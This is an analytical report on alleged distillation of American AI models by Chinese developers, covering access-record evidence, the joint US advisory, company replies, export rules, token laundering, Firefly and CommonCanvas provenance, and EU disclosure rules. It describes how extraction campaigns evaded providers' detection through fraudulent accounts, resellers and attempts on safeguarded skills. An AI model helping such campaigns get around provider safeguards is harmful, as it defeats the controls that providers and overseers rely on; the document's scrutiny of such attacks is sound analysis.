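### How much, by what route, and who knew

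If better tests confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that K3 resembles Claude, they would show that Claude's text very probably reached K3. The amount would still be unknown, because the strength of a resemblance is a poor guide to how much a student model gained from its teacher. A few dozen answers can leave a detectable trace, and the early imitators of ChatGPT picked up its manner but little of its knowledge. A student may also gain a good deal from a teacher it barely resembles.

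How Claude's outputs reached K3 would also be unknown. Moonshot's staff could have queried Claude through false accounts, bought a dataset from a contractor who had done so, downloaded conversations that users had posted, or trained on the outputs of a third model that had learned from Claude. Each of these routes could produce a model that sometimes calls itself Claude and writes a little like it. They differ in who broke an agreement and whether anyone at Moonshot knew. K3's outputs can't settle those points, so other evidence is needed, such as the logs of the company whose model supplied the answers.

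## Accusations based on access records, 2025 to 2026

A company that sells access to its model can record each request, the account that sent it and the model's answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on such records to accuse Chinese developers of distillation, and three US agencies have since made similar accusations. Access records can show who sent the requests, which nobody can learn from a released model. They are relevant to the prohibition on using a teacher's outputs, but not to restrictions on the data that trained the teacher.

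### From an account to a company

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that wants to use it is unlikely to open an account in its own name. According to the accusers, the Chinese firms disguised their traffic with false accounts and bought access through resellers. An investigator therefore starts with accounts that seem unrelated and has to work out who is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the kinds of evidence it uses, which fit into three steps:

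1. Look for requests that resemble data collection. One request for a careful data analysis is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are not.
2. Group the accounts that belong together, for example because they share a payment method or send requests in step with one another.
3. Identify the company behind the group from IP addresses, from the technical details recorded with each request (its metadata), and sometimes from what other companies have seen on their own platforms.

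Grouping accounts is essential because each one may look legitimate by itself. The nearly 25,000 accounts that Anthropic later linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, no more than a busy programmer might need.

A reseller's traffic includes requests from people unconnected to the accused firm, so an investigator who attributes all of it to that firm counts too much. Counting only the requests with an obvious link to the firm would miss some. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attributions, but neither it nor OpenAI has published an error rate for them.

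### OpenAI on DeepSeek

The first accusation came within days of R1's release in January 2025. According to Data Center Dynamics, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and that Microsoft believed the accounts were DeepSeek's. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but gave no details. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI also declined to provide details, and that it might struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

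The dates fit the accusation, since DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. But a large flow of data shows only that someone was a heavy user, as many legitimate businesses are.

OpenAI made a more specific claim on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities, citing activity on its own platform and an internal review, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, quote OpenAI as saying it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its restrictions. A link to employees is stronger evidence than one to a company's general traffic. OpenAI also reported that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs in "programmatic ways", which is weak evidence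 by itself because anyone who builds software on a model does the same.

FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington institute that wants stronger defences against Chinese intellectual property theft, calls this new evidence. According to the brief, OpenAI made the memo public. But OpenAI has not released the account records needed to check the memo's claims.

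### Anthropic's accusations of February and June 2026

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three developers at once. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main grounds for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
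| MiniMax | over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Its 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than the roughly 800,000 samples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. The numbers for Moonshot and MiniMax are large enough for a substantial fine-tuning set, if most of the answers were usable.

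In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model can learn from Claude this way without training on any of Claude's writing, so searching its training data for Claude's text would find nothing.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might do that too, so the switch is weaker evidence than the match with MiniMax's product plans.

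Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, made the accusation in a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. The exchanges focused on software engineering, long tasks and "agentic" reasoning, in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions. Anthropic's spokesperson would not go into detail about the letter, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* suggests that Alibaba was after capabilities from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted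 model, but Anthropic later reported that it had seen no attempts to distil that model.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the models that each company allegedly used. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is a weak argument. Scale shows how much effort a company put into collecting answers, but not how much its models depended on them. Measuring that dependence would take something like a comparison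 with the same model trained without those answers.

The agencies also don't say which records led them to each company. The advisory may be based on the agencies' own intelligence, or it may largely repeat what American developers told them, in which case it adds little to the developers' accusations.

Its lists can at least be compared with public release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. These are the dates for the ones that are easy to identify:

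| Models on DeepSeek's list | Public release | Earliest version of V3 or R1 that could have learned from them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025), realistically |
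| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, with about two weeks to spare |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

Most of these models didn't exist when DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so only later revisions could have learned from them. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the agencies' own period had ended. They also came out after the last update to R1, in May 2025. (The list's "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" aren't exact product names. They may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.)

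The most likely explanation is careless drafting. The agencies probably used "R1 and V3" for whole families of models and gave dates that end too early for a list covering most of 2025. The accusation could still be correct for DeepSeek's later models, but the list provides very little evidence about the original R1. The listed models that clearly predate R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. Nolan suggested in 2025 that R1 might have learned from examples generated by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but o1 isn't on the list.

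The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that doesn't forbid using the outputs to train a competitor. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, so Moonshot's use of it would have left no record at OpenAI. The agencies must have learned of it some other way, perhaps from a company that hosts the model. The model's inclusion suggests that the agencies listed the American models Moonshot learned from without checking whether each use was forbidden.

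### Anthropic's September report

Also in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers, with figures for five:

| Developer | Period counted | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
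| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The five counts add up to about 190 million. The daily averages assume that the May-to-July counts cover all 92 days. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average over the two weeks that Anthropic counted was more than three times Moonshot's. Alibaba's 151 million may include part of the 28.8 million reported in June, since the periods overlap. Some of the accounts linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the traffic.

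Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work. Anthropic believes that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Xiaomi, the electronics company behind the MiMo models, allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude and had Claude turn them into cleaner training examples. Some contained names, email addresses and company data. If the users never agreed to this, their private conversations were prohibited data that Xiaomi was rewriting as training text.

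Anthropic gives no counts for MiniMax or SenseTime. It alleges that SenseTime's training material included other people's conversations with Claude, bought from data vendors. Those conversations would be logged under whoever had them with Claude, so a count of SenseTime's requests would not include them. The case against MiniMax is circumstantial. Anthropic traced a reseller to a shell company that MiniMax owns and noticed that the reseller sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's. It infers that MiniMax set up the service to collect training data.

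The agencies write in their advisory that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report doesn't include this claim. Anthropic describes only one attempt on Fable, in which Z.ai tried to collect the model's cyber skills and gave up because of the safeguards. In discussing Moonshot, it names only Opus, an older line of Claude models. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out, but Anthropic, whose records should show whether the extraction happened, hasn't publicly confirmed it.

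On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to the US-funded broadcaster VOA, OpenAI had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. That claim is narrower than the headlines suggest, because it leaves open who was responsible for the rest.

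### What happens after the answer

Access records show the prompts sent from an account and the answers it received. Before an answer can affect a model, the developer has to save it, select it for a training set and train on it. The provider can't see these steps because they happen on the developer's own computers.

A firm can also send millions of requests for reasons other than distillation, such as comparing its product with a competitor's or getting help with code. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software. This may breach Anthropic's terms, but it isn't distillation. Forwarding a customer's request isn't distillation either, unless the firm keeps the answer for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. If that period was typical, forwarding explains only about an eighth of Moonshot's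 count.

Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days to Z.ai, but most of them cleaned up answers that Z.ai had already collected. The same piece of reasoning could therefore be counted more than once, and the number of exchanges overstates how much distinct material Z.ai obtained.

Some requests may themselves contain evidence of training. A developer who asks Claude to repair a training program has to show it the program. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, while Alibaba used it to help build the infrastructure for developing its models. Records of such requests could come close to showing that a developer trained on Claude's outputs. They may be why Anthropic states so firmly that Claude's reasoning went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Anthropic doesn't say how it knows.

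Outsiders can't check the accusations because the accusers have published their conclusions and kept nearly all the evidence private. Anthropic has released the total number of exchanges, approximate dates, the number of accounts, the skills targeted, general descriptions of its methods and an imitation of a typical prompt. It has withheld the account records, the IP addresses, the metadata that led to particular researchers, and the names of the industry partners who corroborated some attributions. Some of this secrecy is justified because the records contain customers' data and could help others escape detection. But in the same September report, Anthropic lists the web domains and a network address used by a group running fake dating apps. It gives no comparable details for any of the distillation cases.

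A provider could test the link to training without publishing its logs. It would measure the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to two groups of Claude's answers: those given to the suspected accounts and those given to other customers on similar subjects. Unusually high probabilities for only the first group would be good evidence that the model trained on those answers, since familiarity with Claude's style picked up from the web should raise the probabilities for both groups about equally. The test would also distinguish answers that a firm used for training from those it only passed on to customers. It requires token probabilities, which anyone can now compute for K3. None of the accusers has reported such a test.

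Even a positive result wouldn't show how much the student gained. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to American performance with far less computing power. That is plausible, but efficient engineering could also explain their performance. Anthropic cites its own research, in which distillation greatly improved coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the accused firms collected. It adds that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little on those subjects.

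The second finding would matter a great deal for a rule against hazardous data. But the report names no models and gives no numbers or controls, so the student model's knowledge of biology may have come from its pretraining, and the later training may only have improved its reasoning about it.

### Replies to the accusations

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, according to Euronext, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six answered requests for comment. But DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned by copying other models' examples, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* also reports, and Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation.

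These denials don't directly contradict the access records. DeepSeek and Moonshot were describing how they trained their models, while the records show who queried Claude. Moonshot could have sent Claude 23 million requests and still gotten most of K3's improvement from the model's architecture. DeepSeek also made its statement in 2025, so it can't be a response to an accusation about July 2026.

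The Chinese government's replies have been broader. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's April 2026 accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Neither comment, as reported, addresses a particular account or model. The advisory alleges that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but not that Beijing ordered them.

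Qian, a commentator quoted by ASIS International, a publication for security professionals, argues that these beliefs lead Americans to see competition with China more as a matter of national security than of innovation, whether or not the beliefs are fully substantiated. A policy based on them could therefore remain in place even if the evidence is later doubted.

Another objection is that the accusers did much the same thing. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* mocked OpenAI in January 2025 for complaining about unauthorised data use after it had trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic faces the same criticism. When it accused Alibaba, music publishers including Universal were suing it, alleging that it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude. One claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic argues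 that the training was fair use.

The objection doesn't make the access records less reliable, and Anthropic's legal positions are consistent. Its complaint against the Chinese firms concerns fraud and broken terms of service, while the publishers' complaint concerns copyright. The two positions are harder to defend as a principle about who may learn from whom. If the publishers are right, the dispute is also a laundering case, with Claude as the intermediate model. Anthropic would have trained Claude on lyrics it had no licence to use, Qwen would have been trained on Claude's answers, and under a lineage reading the publishers could object to Qwen too.

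Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins, since American developers routinely distil their own models. Anthropic's September report defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and "industrial-scale". Both kinds use the same training method, so they differ only in permission, concealment and quantity. A small developer who openly trained on a few thousand of Claude's answers would break Anthropic's terms but fall outside this definition.

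### Government responses

Some American officials have treated the accusations as proven. After OpenAI's memo, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, claimed that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The timing was delicate because President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing the following month, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes.

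Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The commentators at Lawfare doubted that any of this would frighten Chinese developers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign began the day before the memo and continued for six weeks after it.

The June letter asked Congress to make it easier for American developers to share information, tighten controls on China's access to advanced chips, and pass legislation penalising Chinese developers that distil American models. Anthropic wants the first change because it believes that antitrust rules make it harder for competitors to share information. In late June, Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out that existing export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

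The September advisory recommends better detection and more information sharing between companies. It also advises providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Developers who had never queried the American model might also train on deliberately degraded answers, because, according to Anthropic, some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them, often without the customers' knowledge.

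The strongest measure so far is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to certain data centres outside China that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. In guidance of 1 December, the department told some operators already providing such services that they need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. The rule doesn't forbid distillation, but it may limit how much a developer can do with the answers it collects.

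### The delays of November 2026

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai's next major model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. According to VOA's summary of the report, Z.ai had planned the release for November, and one source thought the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

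These sources mainly blamed the restrictions on computing. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told VOA that measures against distillation could affect some Chinese developers sooner, because the measures interfere with post-training for the smaller releases between flagship models. He expected the computing restrictions to matter most for the large pretraining runs behind the flagships.

A developer that slows down after losing access to Claude probably depended on it for something. The slowdown is indirect evidence of distillation that doesn't rely on the accusers' logs. But the developer may have used Claude for programming help as well as for distillation, and losing either could delay a release. In this case, the new rule is another possible cause. It had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, so it can hardly explain the whole delay, though Z.ai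 may have changed its plans in anticipation of the rule.

Future releases could help separate these causes. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. The new rule should therefore hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more. If all four companies' smaller updates slowed by a similar amount, the loss of access to American models would be a better explanation than the loss of computing power.

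## Contested data that reached a model through a generator

The companies accused of distilling Claude and GPT have said little about their training data, but other developers have disclosed more. Adobe's image model and CommonCanvas were both trained on material their developers had permission to use, although some of it came from generators trained on images scraped from the web.

### Adobe Firefly

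Adobe released its image generator, Firefly, as a beta in March 2023 and to the public that September. It trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of licensed images, and sold it as a "commercially safe" alternative to models trained on scraped images, such as Midjourney. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that some of the training images came from Midjourney and other AI tools. Adobe said AI-generated images made up about 5% of the training set, according to The Star's reprint of the report, *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024).

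Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock, which began formally accepting AI-generated work in late 2022. By April 2024 the library held about 57 million such images, 14% of the total. Contributors had to label an image as AI-generated but didn't have to name the tool, so Adobe may not know how much of the 5% came from Midjourney.

Adobe replied that it moderates every image to keep out other people's intellectual property, trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and references to artists' names. But an image can pass these checks even if the model that generated it was trained on unlicensed work. The Decoder judged that Adobe was technically correct to say it trained only on its own stock library, but was not fully transparent. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg that the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe, but did undermine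 its claim to be different from its rivals. A customer's legal risk depends mostly on what Firefly produces, while Adobe's claim to respect artists also depends on how Midjourney got its data.

The moderation may also have missed artists' names. Creative Bloq quotes a social media post claiming that many of the AI images used for Firefly still had these names in their metadata, left over from the prompts. Some of the artists were suing Stability AI, another developer of image models. The post, as quoted, gives no count, and a name in the metadata doesn't show that Firefly learned to connect the name with a style. But if the post is right, anyone who inspected the files could have found the names.

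Most of this became known through Adobe's messages to contributors on Discord, a chat service. In June 2023 an employee wrote that the public version would leave "Gen AI content out of it". By September, another was calling generated images "a small part of the Firefly training dataset". Adobe also paid a bonus to contributors whose work it had used. One of them, Brian Penny, had uploaded thousands of AI images, mostly made with Midjourney, and was surprised to receive it. Adobe's public marketing never made this clear. Without the Discord messages, an outsider would have had to detect from Firefly's pictures that 5% of its training images were AI-generated, which is much harder than anything Li's group attempted with their test for whole collections of images.

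Adobe employees disagreed about the practice from early on, and some suggested phasing out the generated images. One employee told Bloomberg that there were no plans to do so. Adobe doesn't seem to have said since whether later versions of Firefly still train on generated images.

### CommonCanvas

A generator supplied all of the text used to train CommonCanvas, but the pictures were not generated. In *CommonCanvas* (2024, first released as a preprint in October 2023), Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues tried to match the well-known image model Stable Diffusion 2 using only photographs under Creative Commons licences. They collected about 67 million from the photo-sharing site Flickr, leaving out any whose licence forbids derivative works. About 26 million of them also allow commercial use.

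Gokaslan and colleagues chose Creative Commons photographs to train an image generator, partly to avoid the unsettled copyright status of LAION's data. Image generators learn from pictures paired with descriptions, but less than a third of the photographs came with any text, which was often just a title or a web address. The group therefore used BLIP-2, a captioning model, to describe every picture. BLIP-2 had learned from LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web.

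The CommonCanvas paper defends its use of BLIP-2's captions in three ways. First, a caption discards most of what is in a picture. BLIP-2 described an openly licensed image of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and from that caption CommonCanvas drew a dog that looked nothing like Snoopy. The paper emphasises that its team had access only to captions like this one and never to LAION's images. Second, legal experts it cites expect many uses of such models to count as fair use, especially when the outputs don't resemble the training data. Third, even a LAION caption that BLIP-2 repeated word for word might not be protected, because the US Copyright Office says that short phrases often contain too little authorship. The paper leaves the precise legal arguments to experts.

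This is a convincing defence against claims over LAION's pictures. If the captions average ten tokens, all 67 million of them could carry at most 1.4 gigabytes at the earlier ceiling of 16.6 bits per token. That is about 28 bits for each of the 400 million images in LAION-400M, far too few to store a picture.

The Snoopy example shows what gets lost between a licensed picture and its caption, but the contested data is LAION's. BLIP-2 learned from LAION how to describe pictures, and CommonCanvas depends on that skill for every caption it trained on. A rule against benefiting from LAION at all would prohibit this. The defence is also limited to copyright. The paper notes that LAION's datasets were no longer public because they contained child sexual abuse material, and a rule aimed at that material wouldn't depend on whether copyright protects short phrases.

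Removing the generator wouldn't have solved every copyright problem either. A photographer can license a photograph of a Snoopy toy but not the character. When prompted with hints such as "ice princess", CommonCanvas sometimes produced figures close to Elsa from *Frozen*, though it generally depicted famous characters less faithfully than Stable Diffusion 2 did. The licensed photographs are a likely source of these resemblances.

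The second connection to LAION is through the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. For a fair comparison with Stable Diffusion 2, the group used the same kind of encoder, OpenCLIP, which was also trained on LAION. CommonCanvas can't interpret a prompt without it, but a list of datasets and generators could leave it out because it produced none of the training data.

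Both connections are public only because Gokaslan and colleagues disclosed them. They trace the captions back to LAION-400M in a diagram and mention the encoder's training in two brief remarks in the text, but leave both out of the abstract. Fairly Trained would presumably refuse to certify CommonCanvas or the version of Firefly that Adobe trained in 2023, because its data requirements also cover generators and third-party models.

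### Token laundering

When the generator is a language model, its owner often also restricts how others may use its outputs. Suppose developer A's terms forbid customers to build competing models with its model's outputs. Developer B does so anyway and releases its own model under an open licence. Developer C then trains on the outputs of B's model, as the licence allows. Some people call this "token laundering", because C benefits from the outputs of A's model without breaking any agreement of its own.

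DeepSeek is the obvious candidate for B. OpenAI accuses it of distillation, and it released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that places no limits on training other models. (V2 and V3 came with a separate DeepSeek licence for the model, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum.) The link from OpenAI to R1 is disputed, but the legal question would be the same for any B.

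Whether the laundering works depends on which right someone tries to enforce:

| Source of the restriction | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|
| A's terms of use | Bound, if B accepted them | Not bound as to B's outputs |
| A's trade secrets | Possibly liable, if B used deception | Possibly liable, if C knew or should have known |
| A licence that treats student models as derivatives | Bound, if B accepted it | Bound only if C also accepted it |
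| Copyright in works that A trained on | Possibly liable, if B's model reproduces them | Possibly liable, if C's model reproduces them |

The argument holds for terms of use. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and C made A no promise about B's outputs. This is probably true even if C has an account with A. OpenAI's terms, for instance, define output as what its service returns in response to the customer's input, so they don't cover text from R1. A can't easily rely on copyright in the answers either, because OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the customer, and US copyright law generally doesn't protect text without a human author.

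The same thing can happen without any breach by B. Researchers at Stanford published S1, a set of 1,000 reasoning problems with worked solutions written by Google's Gemini. This is the set that Zhang and colleagues used to test for distillation. Whatever Google's terms required of the Stanford group, someone who only downloads the file makes no promise to Google.

Trade secret law could reach further. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal newsletter, argues that a customer who knowingly breaks an accepted ban on distillation can't defend the breach as reverse engineering, which is ordinarily a lawful way to learn a secret. It adds that getting around access controls makes the conduct misappropriation. US law also covers people who acquire a secret knowing, or having reason to know, that someone else obtained it improperly. After A has publicly accused B, C might find it harder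 to claim ignorance. But A would have to show that B's model contains a secret, which is difficult when A sells its answers to millions of people.

A could also write its licence to cover later models. Another discussion on the same forum, *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, quotes a draft clause under which a model counts as a derivative if someone used distillation or synthetic data to make it behave like the original. Google's Gemma terms contain a similar definition. Such a clause can require B to pass on A's conditions. If B ignores it and uses the MIT licence, A can sue B, but C still hasn't agreed to A's conditions. Copyright in A's parameters, if there is any, probably wouldn't help, because a student model trained on text contains no copy of them.

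Authors and artists are in a stronger position than A, because copyright doesn't depend on an agreement. If A's model memorised a novel and passages from it reach C's model through B's, the novelist may have a claim against C even if C knew nothing about it. B's licence is no defence, because B can't license rights it never had, and the MIT licence expressly excludes any guarantee that the material is non-infringing. Copyright doesn't protect the novel's facts or ideas, so the novelist has no copyright claim if C's model learned only those. Laundering is therefore more effective against a developer's ban on competing models than against an author whose sentences are still recognisable.

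Companies now offer tools for finding generators whose output may lawfully be used for training. *Distillable Models and Synthetic Data Pipelines with NeMo Data Designer* (Goyal, 2025) introduced a label for models whose licences allow this use. The label appears on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. OpenRouter gets the licence information from developers and providers, and customers can restrict their requests to labelled models. NVIDIA's *How to Build License-Compliant Synthetic Data Pipelines for AI Model Distillation* uses this setting to generate questions and answers about products, and promises specialised models "without compliance risk".

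These tools check only the generator's own licence. In the chain above, C would correctly learn from the label that B allows training, but would learn nothing about A or the works A trained on. That is enough to avoid a dispute with B, but it doesn't justify NVIDIA's promise, because a copyright owner further back in the chain could still have a claim.

### Musk's testimony about xAI

American developers have long been suspected of training on each other's outputs, but few have admitted it. One admission came in April 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure. Musk owns xAI, a competing developer that makes the Grok models. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether he knew what distillation was, and Musk said it meant using one AI model to train another.

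Savitt then asked whether xAI had done that with OpenAI. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models to Train Its Own* records Musk's reply as "Generally all the AI companies [do that]." When Savitt said that this was a yes, he answered, "Partly." WIRED describes its account as the best its reporter could capture, so the official transcript may differ slightly.

Some reports made Musk's answer sound more definite. TechCrunch's headline was *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, while Semafor wrote more cautiously that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models "to some extent". In the reported exchange, Musk doesn't name a model, an amount or a date. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training*, he also described the practice as a standard way to validate models. If xAI used GPT to grade answers and then trained Grok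 on the grades, GPT was a generator for Grok. If xAI only compared the two models' scores, that wasn't distillation, though that reading would fit poorly with the definition Musk had just given.

Even so, a sworn admission by the company's owner is better evidence of some distillation than a resemblance between Grok and GPT would be. It is much weaker evidence about other companies, because Musk had no obvious way of knowing what all his competitors did, and saying that everyone does it made xAI look better. The legal newsletter lists SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, among the providers whose own terms forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs.

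The admission came out almost by accident, in a lawsuit that Musk had brought himself and that wasn't about distillation. If he had settled before the trial, he would probably never have had to answer Savitt's question.

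## What present rules make developers declare

xAI's use of OpenAI's models became public because a lawyer happened to ask about it in court. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to answer a similar question in writing. Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including one with open weights, must publish a summary of its training content. The law calls such a developer a provider.

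### The EU's public summary

Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its section on synthetic data requires them to state whether they, or someone working for them, used an AI model to create data and then trained directly on that model's outputs. The instructions name distillation and also cover feedback from a model during reinforcement learning, so a developer that used Claude's grades as rewards, as Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing, would have to declare it.

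If the generator is a general-purpose model available on the market, the provider must also give its name and a link to that model's own summary, where there is one. For any other generator, including the provider's own unreleased models, the provider must give "information about the model", including a general description of its training data, if known, as far as rights holders may need it and to prevent "circumvention of the disclosure obligations" elsewhere in the template. Without this requirement, a developer could train an unreleased model on a dataset it preferred not to list, then declare only the text that the model wrote.

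A reader could in principle follow the links through a chain of models. In the earlier example, C's summary would name B and link to B's summary, which would name A and link to A's. Each developer would describe only its own data and its immediate generators, but together the summaries would come close to a lineage declaration.

The prohibited corpus D, which contains about 250 million tokens, might still not appear anywhere. If D was a public dataset, A's developer must name it only if it exceeds 3% of all the public text datasets used for training, which means those datasets must total less than about 8.3 billion tokens. If A's developer scraped D from a website, the summary must list the site only if it is among the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content (with a lower requirement for small companies). If the rights holders licensed D commercially, the summary need only state that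 the developer licensed some text.

The chain could also break at B. In its guidelines on which models the rules cover, the European Commission (2025) normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for language models is

$$C\approx 6PD_{\text{tokens}}$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $P$ the number of parameters and $D_{\text{tokens}}$ the number of training tokens. If B has 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the result is $4.2\times10^{21}$, far below the line. B would probably need no summary, and C's developer would have to describe B's data itself, if it knew what the data was. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish, and their providers may leave gaps where the information is unavailable or too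 burdensome to retrieve.

### Generators that the summary can leave out

The synthetic-data section covers only data that the provider created or had someone create. A public dataset such as UltraChat, which was generated with ChatGPT, belongs in the section on public datasets. The provider must name the dataset if it is large enough, but doesn't have to name ChatGPT. ChatGPT answers on scraped web pages count as scraped data. DeepSeek says this is how OpenAI's text reached its base model. If that is true, DeepSeek wouldn't have to mention OpenAI in the synthetic-data section. Adobe could presumably list its contributors' Midjourney images as licensed.

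The section also excludes models used "to clean or enrich data", and the Commission gives writing text descriptions of images as one example. This exclusion would seem to cover BLIP-2, even though it wrote every caption that CommonCanvas trained on. It's also unclear whether the section includes a model that only selects training examples, although selection alone can pass on a preference.

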